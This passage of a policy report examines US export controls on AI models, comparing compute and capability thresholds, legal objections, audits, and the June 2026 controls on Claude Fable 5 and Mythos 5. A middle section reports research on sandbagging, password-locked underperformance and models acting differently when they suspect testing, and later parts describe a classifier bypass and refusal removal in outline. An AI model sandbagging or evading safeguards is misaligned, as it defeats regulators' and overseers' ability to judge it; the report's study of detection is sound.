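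Encryption review is a better precedent for using capability evaluations in a licensing review than for using them to trigger one. A simple property identifies the encryption products that need attention, and experts then examine them under a deadline. Encryption reviewers can do much of their work from a technical description, though. Reviewers of an AI model couldn't tell from a description of its architecture whether it could take over a network, so they would need test results or time to run the tests themselves.

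### Controls defined by function

The Wassenaar members tried a purely functional description in December 2013, when they added controls related to "intrusion software". They defined it as software that is designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or defeat a device's protective measures, and that also extracts or changes data or makes a program run instructions supplied from outside. The entries covered systems for generating, operating or delivering intrusion software, and technology for developing it, but did not directly control the software itself.

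Security researchers quickly pointed out that defenders needed much the same material. To fix a flaw in a widely used program, a researcher may have to send a colleague in another country a working demonstration of how to exploit it. Companies also use intrusion tools to test their own networks. BIS received hundreds of comments on the version it proposed in May 2015, and the United States went back to the other members to renegotiate.

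In December 2017, the group narrowed the software controls and exempted technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. BIS published its own rule in October 2021, almost eight years after the original agreement. The rule included a new license exception for many legitimate transfers.

The 2013 definition was vaguely worded, but even a clear definition of software that defeats security measures would cover tools used by both attackers and defenders. A numerical capability threshold would have the same problem, since a model that can take over a test network is also useful to the company that owns the network. The threshold would at least exclude tools that perform the function badly, whereas the 2013 definition applied regardless of how well the software worked.

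China also uses functional descriptions. In August 2020, its commerce and science ministries added several AI technologies to their catalogue of technologies that companies can't export without permission. The additions included technology for interactive AI interfaces and technology for personalized information recommendations based on data analysis, which commentators widely took to cover TikTok's algorithm. The entries describe what the technology is for but set no level of performance.

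China's catalogue describes restricted AI technology by function, which gives Chinese officials room to decide whether a particular deal matters. This works partly because an exporter of restricted technology is supposed to get initial approval before it begins substantive negotiations, and then a license for the transfer. Most American exporters never contact BIS, so the same descriptions would leave many of them guessing whether they need a license. Although the catalogue shows that a government can restrict AI by function, it doesn't show that exporters can tell in advance whether such a restriction covers them.

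### What a capability entry would need

The machine tool, supercomputer and encryption controls let exporters find out whether they needed a license without arguing over the wording. Machine tool builders could follow a public standard, and supercomputer manufacturers could use a formula. The encryption rules combined a simple trigger with a deadline for the review. Each control worked for a while, but the computer and encryption rules needed regular changes to stay useful.

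None of the AI evaluations discussed so far has a test method that could serve the same purpose as ISO 230-2. AISI has described its simulated networks, but a developer would need the simulation itself, as well as the exact tools, token limit and scoring rules, to classify its model. ARC-AGI-3 comes closer because it has a standard harness and a fixed scoring method, but a developer can't run the private games itself.

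Publishing a full AI test would create problems that publishing a machine tool standard doesn't. Unlike a lathe, a model can memorize the test if its developer trains it on the published tasks, deliberately or by accident. Realistic tasks involving weapons could also help people who want to build them. BIS might publish the method and a set of practice tasks but keep the final tasks private. The developer could then estimate its result but would have to rely on someone else for the official one.

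AI testers provide some of the information needed for a tolerance, such as METR's 95% intervals. A tolerance also needs a rule for what happens when a result is uncertain, such as the 18-month recheck for machine tools. Eighteen months would be far too long for AI, given how much Mythos Preview seems to have improved in about a month.

AISI and METR also do not have to answer exporters by a particular date. BIS has 14 days to answer a company's classification request, but that deadline depends on officials being able to classify the item from technical information. A capability entry would need a testing body with enough staff and computing power to meet the legal deadline. It would also need to specify what happens if the testers are late. Delay generally favors the exporter under the encryption rules, but BIS might not want to accept that for a model it suspected of being dangerous.

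Capability is therefore not always too vague for a control list. With a published test method, a fixed pass mark and an official result by a deadline, an entry for network-attack capability could be about as definite as the machine tool entry once the result came out. Before then, an AI developer would usually know much less than a machine tool builder about whether it needed a license, and a compute threshold would be easier to plan for.

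### Constitutional objections

In US law, a rule violates the constitutional right to due process if it is too vague to give people fair notice of what it forbids or to give officials some standards for enforcing it. A control list entry that covered models "capable of causing serious harm", with no test or examples, would be an obvious target for a challenge on these grounds.

Vagueness challenges to export controls face a high bar. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court said that economic regulations receive a less strict vagueness test, partly because businesses can be expected to check the rules and may be able to ask the agency to clarify them. The Court also tolerates more vagueness in civil rules than in criminal ones, and requiring proof that the defendant knew its conduct was illegal can reduce the vagueness. BIS's classification rulings would help it defend a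 control-list entry based on capability, provided that officials could determine whether a model was covered.

In *United States v. Wu* (2013), defendants who had exported electronics to China argued that the government's list of controlled military items was too vague. A federal appeals court rejected that argument, but it overturned convictions on two counts because the trial judge had told the jury to accept the State Department's later decision that the parts were on the list. By analogy, the government might have trouble convicting a developer based on a test that officials first ran after the export, unless the jury could decide for itself whether the model met the published description.

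A classified benchmark, such as the one the US government is planning, would give a developer fair notice only if officials told the developer its result. A letter that names a model, like the one Anthropic received in June 2026, gives notice to its recipient but doesn't help anyone else. There is international precedent for similar notices. In 2003, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to require permission for exports of unlisted dual-use items when they informed the exporter of a possible military use in a country under an arms embargo. That agreement ties the notice to a particular use and destination, not just to the item's capability.

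The other constitutional objection, which comes from the encryption disputes of the 1990s, is that computer code is a form of speech. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), an appeals court panel found that the license requirement for encryption source code was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The full court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion, so the decision is not binding. The government then relaxed its rules. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

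The government can regulate code even when it is protected as speech. Courts have recognized that code also makes machines do things. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court upheld restrictions on software for unlocking DVDs because they targeted what the software did rather than any idea it expressed. Model weights look more like this functional side of code, since people don't read billions of parameters to learn what a programmer thinks. A developer might reply that the weights reflect its choices about how the model should speak. The legal status of weights is still largely unsettled.

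The choice of trigger could affect the First Amendment objection to a rule like 4E091. A compute threshold applies regardless of the content of a model's output. A biology test might bring a model under control because of the information the model can explain, which looks more like regulating the content of speech. A test of whether a model can break into a network is easier to defend as regulation of conduct. The exclusion for published weights also weakens the objection, because it leaves a developer free to share its model with everyone.

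If a court treated weights as speech, the review process could matter as much as what triggers the license requirement. Courts are suspicious of systems that leave permission to speak to an official's discretion without a prompt deadline or judicial review, and the *Bernstein* panel found that the encryption rules lacked both. The 2018 export control statute still exempts most BIS decisions from the usual court review of agency action. A capability test that took months would also make delays harder to avoid.

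## Gaming and verification under each kind of trigger

A developer that wants to avoid applying for a license can try to keep its model under the licensing threshold. Under a compute threshold, it has to use less compute or hide some of what it used, but under a capability threshold it only needs a low test score, which it can get without making the model it sells any less capable. BIS would therefore have to look for different kinds of cheating under each trigger, using different evidence.

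### Staying under a compute limit

The best-documented case of designing a product to fit under an AI-related limit involves Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips. In October 2022 the United States restricted chips that exceeded limits on both processing performance and the speed of their connections to other chips. Export Compliance Daily reports that Nvidia then developed the A800 and H800 to comply. They had slower connections than the A100 and H100 they were based on but did the main AI calculations just as fast, and Nvidia could legally sell them to China.

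BIS closed the gap a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which stopped using connection speed to identify restricted chips and added a limit on performance density, roughly a chip's processing performance divided by its area. Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule Regarding Advanced Computing* quotes the reason for the new limit: buyers could otherwise have got around the rule by "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips". BIS also told exporters to notify it before sending certain chips just below the limit to China and other arms-embargoed countries. The government then has 25 days to decide whether the shipment needs a license.

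The A800 worked because Nvidia could reduce a property that the rule measured and keep most of what its customers wanted. A model developer can do something similar, also legally, if better data or training methods make up for less compute. It could also stop training at 9.9 × 10^25 operations and lose almost nothing. BIS could do what it did for chips and require developers to report models that fall somewhat below the threshold, such as any trained with more than 5 × 10^25 operations. A capability threshold could have a similar reporting requirement.

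Splitting up the training wouldn't have brought a developer under the threshold in 4E091, because the entry counted all the training behind the weights, wherever and whenever it took place. But splitting it up can make a large training run harder to notice. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that inspectors could ignore data centers with too few chips for a large run. However, progress in distributed training may let developers combine many small clusters. BIS's 2026 chip rule adds together data centers that share workloads, but BIS still has to find out which ones do.

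A developer could more easily hide its use of another model's outputs. Generated text in a training dataset often looks like any other text, so an auditor with complete records of the developer's chips could still get the compute total wrong. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that in June 2026, researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Nobody has proved this, and Z.ai didn't respond to Axios. If it were true, the count under 4E091 might have to include the compute used to train one of the American models, which Z.ai doesn't know.

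### Scoring low on purpose

A model sandbags when it scores below its true ability, whether because its developer trained it to or because of its own behavior. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) summarizes earlier research by van der Weij and colleagues, which found that leading models could do badly on tests of dangerous abilities while keeping their general performance. A developer could in principle submit a model that fails a network-attack test and still sell it as an excellent coding model.

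*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors would catch a model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms on tests. Researchers from AISI, Anthropic and FAR.AI split into two teams. The red team prepared five models. Two did worse on at least one test unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three did not sandbag. The red team could also give the models odd habits, such as switching languages, to create false alarms. The blue team, made up of three or four people, had to identify which models were sandbagging.

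The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and use "probes", which look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three honest models of sandbagging. The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and classified two correctly, as many as it would have by accusing all five.

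The training worked much better than these results suggest. After training on a single correct example from the test, every sandbagging model performed at its full ability, but the auditors were still confused because some honest models also improved.

That confusion would be less of a problem for an export control than it was in the game, because BIS needs to know what a recipient could get out of the weights, and the recipient could do the same training. If an honest model improves a lot after training on one example, the higher score is the relevant one. BIS would have to prove sandbagging only if it wanted to punish the developer for it.

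It isn't clear that this method would work on a real attempt to deceive BIS. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model with a password may be easier to restore than one that sandbags for other reasons. Their tests had clear right answers, and training on examples from a different test didn't work. For The Last Ones, a correct example would presumably be a complete 32-step attack. The study covered only ten models, five of them from an easier practice game, and had one blue team, so it doesn't give a reliable detection rate.

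An easier check comes from forensic psychology. Someone who knows nothing about a subject should get about 25 answers right by guessing on a 100-question test with four options per question. The chance of getting 10 or fewer right is about 1 in 7,000, so a person who claims ignorance and scores that low probably knows the answers and is avoiding them. Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, tried this check on small language models instructed to underperform. It didn't catch them, because they tended to favor particular answer positions, such as the second option, instead of avoiding the right answer.

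The follow-up trial in *Option-Order Randomisation* shuffled the answer options and checked whether models favoured certain positions. Such a bias may be a useful warning sign, but the paper acknowledges that a sophisticated model could imitate both the accuracy and the answer pattern of a weaker one. In the auditing game, the red team had already fooled the blue team by training models to imitate a weaker model.

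Sandbagging can also happen without the developer's involvement if a model recognizes that it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, reported that the rate at which a model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to 20.6% over an experimental training run. They also found that models took fewer covert actions, such as hiding information from users, when they believed they were being tested.

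*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) describes a similar trend in China, where models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the American level in a few months. For example, the reasoning of DeepSeek's V4 Pro included a remark that a scenario was probably fictional.

This is only indirect evidence about capability tests. The Apollo and OpenAI tests measured how models behaved rather than what they were able to do, and a model that recognizes a capability test might try harder. Written reasoning is also imperfect evidence of whether a model recognizes a test, since it can do so without mentioning it. But the results weaken the assumption that a model behaves the same way in a test as it will for a customer.

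### Commercial reasons to score high

An obvious reply is that developers want high scores to attract customers and investors. Published results do seem to overstate capability. According to CAISI (2026), DeepSeek's own data made V4 Pro look about as capable as two American models released roughly two months earlier. CAISI chose its tests in advance, included some that weren't public, and found V4 Pro closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* points out that DeepSeek made a more modest claim in its technical paper, where it put the gap at three to six months.

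Developers even advertise dangerous abilities. In August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would delay releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company still published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks.

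However, neither DeepSeek nor Z.ai needed a license that depended on these scores. If a high score meant waiting 90 days to serve a foreign customer, a developer would have to weigh the publicity against the delay. It could also advertise its model's high scores in one area and hide the model's abilities in another. Hiding abilities is probably harder in cybersecurity, where customers who want a model to fix bugs also want it to find them, than in biology, where few customers would miss a model's ability to troubleshoot virus production.

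Developers still have a commercial incentive to advertise their models' capabilities, and BIS can compare those claims with the scores they submit. If a developer tells customers that its model is the best available at finding software flaws but submits a mediocre score, BIS can ask why. It could treat the mismatch as a red flag, much as it treats suspicious behavior by an exporter's customer.

A high score can be misleading too. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* describes an evaluation by the security company Irregular of how well GLM-5.3 finds flaws in open-source code. In roughly 80% of the successful runs that the researchers examined, code that the model reconstructed from memory helped it. The model might therefore do much worse on unfamiliar software. If BIS used such a test as a trigger, it could require a license for a model that has mostly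 memorized old flaws. Such a model could still do harm, though, since many real networks run out-of-date software.

### Changes after export

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) mentions "abliteration", a way for a recipient to remove a model's refusals by altering its weights. CAISI therefore treats its safeguard tests as a lower limit on how easily someone could misuse the model. For some attacks, a user might get help from GLM-5.2 without altering it. The model refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved developing working attacks on software.

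Recipients of exported weights can also add abilities through post-training. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, released about two months earlier, and said that "every gain comes from post-training". Z.ai is an experienced developer, and most recipients couldn't match it, but a foreign government or a large company might.

A compute threshold at least covers some later changes to a model. Under 4E091, further training added to the model's compute total, so a recipient that improved a model might have needed a license to send the new version to someone else. Removing a model's refusals takes so little compute that the total would barely change. Under a capability threshold, removing them could push the model over the threshold, unless BIS's testers had already removed them before scoring it.

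BIS could also license the model on the condition that the recipient doesn't modify it. To check, BIS would need access to computers in another country, and the recipient could keep an unmodified copy to show inspectors. This difficulty is the same whichever trigger brought the model under control.

### A compute audit

Suppose BIS suspects that a developer trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and didn't apply for a license. An auditor can estimate the total from four numbers:

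operations = chips × seconds × peak operations per second × utilization

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that the training program actually uses. If the developer ran 50,000 chips for 90 days, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second and 40% utilization, the total is

50,000 × (7.776 × 10^6) × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 1.6 × 10^26

The model is well over the 10^26 threshold, which it would have passed after 58 days at this rate. At 25% utilization, however, the total would be only 9.7 × 10^25, just under the threshold. An auditor who can confirm the number of chips and the dates, but not the utilization, knows only that the developer used no more than 3.9 × 10^26 operations.

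The number of chips is easier to confirm than their utilization. An Nvidia H100 server holds eight chips and draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so 50,000 chips need more than 60 megawatts before cooling. A company can't easily hide that from its electricity supplier, and the chip seller or cloud provider also has records. The developer's training logs record utilization. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that inspectors rerun part of the recorded work to see whether the results match. They could also use measurements of the chips' activity to distinguish training from other uses, such as answering customers' questions.

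Governments and chip companies are already building some of the systems that an audit would use. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia will require some overseas cloud companies to use a tool that verifies the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits. The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. BIS's new chip rule covers remote access used to train models for Chinese companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), so the rule's customer checks could also help.

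Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to track advanced chips, through facility inspections, company attestations or location signals. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said people from Nvidia had told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

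Tracking can show that 50,000 chips are in a particular building, but not whether they are training one large model or running a thousand small ones. Inspectors would need much closer access to find that out. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty under which countries would accept continuous on-site verification of how data centers use their chips. That would be a lot to ask of companies for an export rule.

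Small training runs are also much harder to verify. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) limits its proposals to development that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. To check smaller projects, inspectors might have to examine modest computing clusters and even consumer hardware. This is a serious problem for a compute threshold that has to fall as training becomes more efficient. At the same utilization as before, a developer could reach 10^24 operations in 90 days with about 320 of the same chips, which would use less electricity than many office buildings or factories.

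### A capability audit

To check a capability score, BIS would need the model itself, people who know how to test it, and enough time. It would also need to be confident that the testers had brought out the model's full ability.

Access is the first obstacle. CAISI was able to test American closed-weight models without some of their safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do. Even then, it left the models' trained-in refusals in place, and it didn't test any model with its refusals removed. Its scores are useful for comparing models, but they may understate what a recipient could do with the weights.

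Testers' estimates can be less precise when they have less access to a model, as happened with Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot released the model on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), first published on July 23, explains that the testers ran only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. They based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on a single benchmark, ExploitBench, so the estimate had a wider margin of error than those for other models.

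In the same assessment, Kimi K3 completed the attack in The Last Ones once in ten attempts, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of about 2% to 40% for its success rate. Under the hypothetical rule that requires a license at a 50% success rate, it would not need one, at least based on results with the testers' tools and token limit. The testers got a useful result within a week, but they worked for one of the few organizations that had already built such a test.

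Testers may also need the developer's advice. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used a special prompt from Z.ai, and scores were 5% to 10% lower without that prompt. Z.ai had published the prompt because it wanted the model to do well. A developer that wanted a low score could choose not to disclose which settings work best.

Even careful testers can get different results for the same model on the same benchmark. CAISI's July report gives GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9 percentage points. The Kimi K3 assessment, published about two weeks later, gives it 24%. The setup may have changed slightly between the two. The difference hardly affects the models' ranking, since Kimi K3 scored 32%, but it would matter to a developer if the licensing threshold were 23%.

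One advantage of a capability audit over a compute audit is that it can be repeated. If BIS keeps a copy of the exact weights, it can test them again later with better tools, without having to trust the developer's records. An auditor can't check a compute figure the same way, because that would mean repeating something like a 90-day training run on 50,000 chips.

### Foreign models

This advantage is greatest when a foreign developer publishes its model's weights. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers without needing Z.ai's permission. To check its setup, it reproduced two of the company's published benchmark results. CAISI couldn't have measured training compute this way, because the weights show how many parameters a model has, but not how much data the developer trained it on or whether another model generated that data.

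Testing foreign open-weight models can help BIS judge whether a control on a comparable American model would achieve anything. It does little to help BIS enforce a license requirement, because the agency's rules generally exclude published weights.

The answer depends on which test BIS uses. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed-weight models released four to seven months earlier. CAISI, which combined cyber with other abilities, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. Results for GLM-5.3 vary even more. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports three of the assessments in the table, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports the one by A Security, an Israeli company.

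| Tester | GLM-5.3's result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Completed 3 of 13 attack scenarios | GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar test |
| Anthropic | Produced working attacks in 12% of attempts | Anthropic's Mythos: 14% |
| NIST, CAISI's parent agency | Best open-weight model for cyber tasks | About four months behind leading US models |
| A Security | Found 86% of planted flaws per run | Matched or beat five US models |

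These results don't necessarily contradict each other. Finding a planted flaw in a web application is easier than carrying out a long attack across a network, and A Security didn't test any of Anthropic's models. Some of the testers also have a stake in the result. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and restricted access to Mythos because it could be misused, so BIS should preferably rely on a government test. But a regulator could use Anthropic's figures to argue that a control on Mythos was nearly pointless, or Irregular's to argue that a control on GPT-6 Astra was still worthwhile.

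BIS has far less evidence when a foreign developer keeps its weights private. BIS testers could sign up as ordinary customers, but they would be testing the model with its safeguards on and couldn't be sure the company was giving them the same model as everyone else. CAISI avoided the Chinese companies' APIs for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and noted that tests run through those services might give different results.

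BIS also cannot rely on published test results. The research company SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021 and found safety results for only 31 (3.6%), according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The companies may have run other tests privately. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers.

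For these closed-weight foreign models, compute is probably easier to estimate than capability. BIS can use chip sales, data center construction and electricity use to set a rough upper limit on how much training a company could have done, even if the company refuses to cooperate. The estimate is less accurate if the company uses smuggled chips or rents computing power in other countries, and it is little help in judging a small model with a dangerous specialty.

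## The June 2026 controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The only US export control known to have restricted particular AI models because of what they could do lasted 18 days. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. It withdrew the requirement on June 30. Officials were worried about cyberattacks, so this is the closest the United States has come to a control triggered by a model's capabilities. But Commerce named the models individually and published no test or threshold score.

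### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block potentially harmful cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few trusted organizations in Project Glasswing for defensive cybersecurity. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to Anthropic who said that the company had tested Fable 5 with the government before the release and received approval to deploy it.

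The government then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. An official cited in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* said the administration tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. It isn't clear how long Anthropic had to respond. The person who spoke to Reuters said the administration contacted the company on June 12, the day of the letter.

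Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Its main requirement, quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), was that Anthropic apply for a license before exporting the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick also threatened criminal and civil penalties. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who isn't a US citizen or permanent resident, or any organization not incorporated in the United States. The requirement therefore applied to a Canadian engineer in Seattle as well as a customer in Beijing, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

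Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

In a second letter on June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5, without a license, to a list of approved entities and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign employees. Anthropic described the approved users as US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed under the original order until June 30, when Lutnick told Anthropic in another letter that it no longer needed a license for either model. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes that letter. Fable 5 came back online on July 1.

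### The evidence about the bypass

Officials gave more than one reason for the control. In the first letter, Lutnick cited a risk that the models would reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but Anthropic said he gave no specific details. The official who spoke to Axios said another company claimed to have bypassed Mythos's safeguards, although most accounts name Fable. The official also said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks.

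David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, made a stronger claim. He said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

These reasons suggest different end dates for the controls. Anthropic could fix a bypass in days and the government might harden its systems in weeks, but foreign intelligence services will presumably always want good hacking tools.

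In the most detailed account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic writes that the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic tried the same work on other models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. All eight models it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. If this is right, the bypass gave an attacker almost nothing new, and no American license requirement could have kept the same ability from users of Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model.

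The only evidence for this comparison is Anthropic's own account. The company didn't publish its prompts or say how many attempts each model needed, and a flaw is easier to find when the tester already knows what to look for. The comparison also covers only the examples in Amazon's report. Officials had some reason to worry about what else the bypass might allow, since Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic says the bypass exposed none of these special abilities.

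Anthropic's view has a little outside support. Ma (2026) reports that a cybersecurity chief executive who saw the findings said the research was not aimed at offensive uses. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed an open letter backing Anthropic's position, though many of them probably hadn't seen the research.

The design of Fable 5's classifiers may explain part of the disagreement. Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, to let fewer harmful ones through. A user who gets past the classifiers may therefore reach only the harmless work inside this "safety margin". Sacks could be right that the safeguards failed even if Anthropic is right that nothing dangerous came out. A licensing officer would need to know what an attacker gains from a bypass, not just whether one exists.

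Anthropic responded with a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. If exactly 1% of attempts got through and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker, and its monitoring systems might also detect repeated attempts. The new classifier also blocks more legitimate coding requests than before.

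Anthropic also reports that CAISI researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which stepped in while the old safeguards were in place, so this verdict would be striking, but Anthropic is the only source for it. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that the decision was based on "our evaluation of the risks", according to S&P Global (2026). When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said assessments were CAISI's job. Without the test results, outsiders can't tell whether Commerce acted against its testers' advice or whether the testers formed their opinion only afterwards.

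### A proposed scale for bypasses

Anthropic argued that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a bypass, or "jailbreak". It is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The proposal scores each bypass on four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools can do the same | Even experts work significantly faster |
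| Breadth | Helps with a narrow task | Helps with many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skill and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Needs specialist knowledge | Anyone can find it online |

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would score low on capability gain, because weaker models could do the same work. It would probably score low on breadth too. Anthropic has published too little to score the bypass on the other two criteria, and publishing more about how it works would be unwise.

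The scale would have given Commerce and Anthropic something more specific to argue about than whether the bypass was "minor" or a "cyber weapon". But the proposal doesn't say how to combine the four scores or what total should lead to government action, so the scale can't yet serve as a licensing threshold. The scores would also change even if the model didn't, because capability gain falls when competitors release better models and discoverability jumps when someone posts the method online.

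The scale measures a way around safeguards, so it is relevant mainly to hosted models and would help little in deciding whether to license an export of weights.

### The legal authority for the letter

Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown. One is 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. The other is section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS require a license when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

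The letter's form fits the statute well. Section 4817(b)(1) gives "informing a person that a license is required" as an example of an interim control. But under the U.S. Code's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*, the power covers technology that the government has identified through an interagency process, which an earlier part of the section requires the president to run. That process has to include a notice and comment period and consider whether controls would limit the technology's spread abroad.

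Commerce has not publicly shown that Fable 5 or Mythos 5 went through this process. Four House members from both parties asked Lutnick about it in a June 18 letter (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Kessler later testified that the control had not gone through an interagency review and didn't need one, because "is informed" letters, unlike license applications, don't require sign-off from other departments. Even if he is right about "is informed" letters in general, it is unclear whether Commerce could use this particular power before anyone had identified the technology.

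Section 744.22(b) avoids the identification problem but is tied to specific countries and users. Mayer Brown calls it unprecedented to use the section to require a license for every foreign person. The risk that the models will be diverted to Russian military intelligence is a weak reason to deny a Norwegian hospital access, unless the government believes Anthropic can't tell a real hospital from a front company.

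It is also uncertain what item Lutnick's letter controlled. The 2025 rule covered model weights, whereas the letter covered the models themselves. The export control statute defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. Lutnick didn't identify any item for which Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was necessary.

### Whether using a model remotely is an export

Even if Commerce can control a model, the developer needs a license only to export or otherwise transfer it. Fable 5's weights stayed on company servers. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as expanding the law to cover the mere use of a model.

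BIS's earlier advice on cloud services mostly points the other way. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) reviews the three opinions the industry has relied on. In 2009, BIS said that a company renting out computing capacity is not the exporter when a customer uses it to produce controlled data and sends the data abroad. In 2011, it concluded that such a company doesn't need deemed export licenses for foreign IT staff who can access customers' data. In 2014, in the case closest to an AI service, BIS found "no export of software" when users run an application in the cloud without downloading it.

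These opinions are not a complete defense for Anthropic. BIS wrote them for particular facts, long before anyone sold access to a model that could write working attacks. Latham & Watkins points out that BIS never intended them as general rules for cloud computing.

For foreign nationals inside the United States, the government also has to show that access is a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably isn't. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release and that potential access to technology doesn't reveal the technology. A Fable user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code.

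The regulations on encrypted files seem to follow the same logic. A company can store properly encrypted technology on most foreign servers without exporting it. It exports the technology when it gives a foreign person the means to read it, such as a decryption key. A Fable customer's password, by contrast, doesn't give access to the model's weights.

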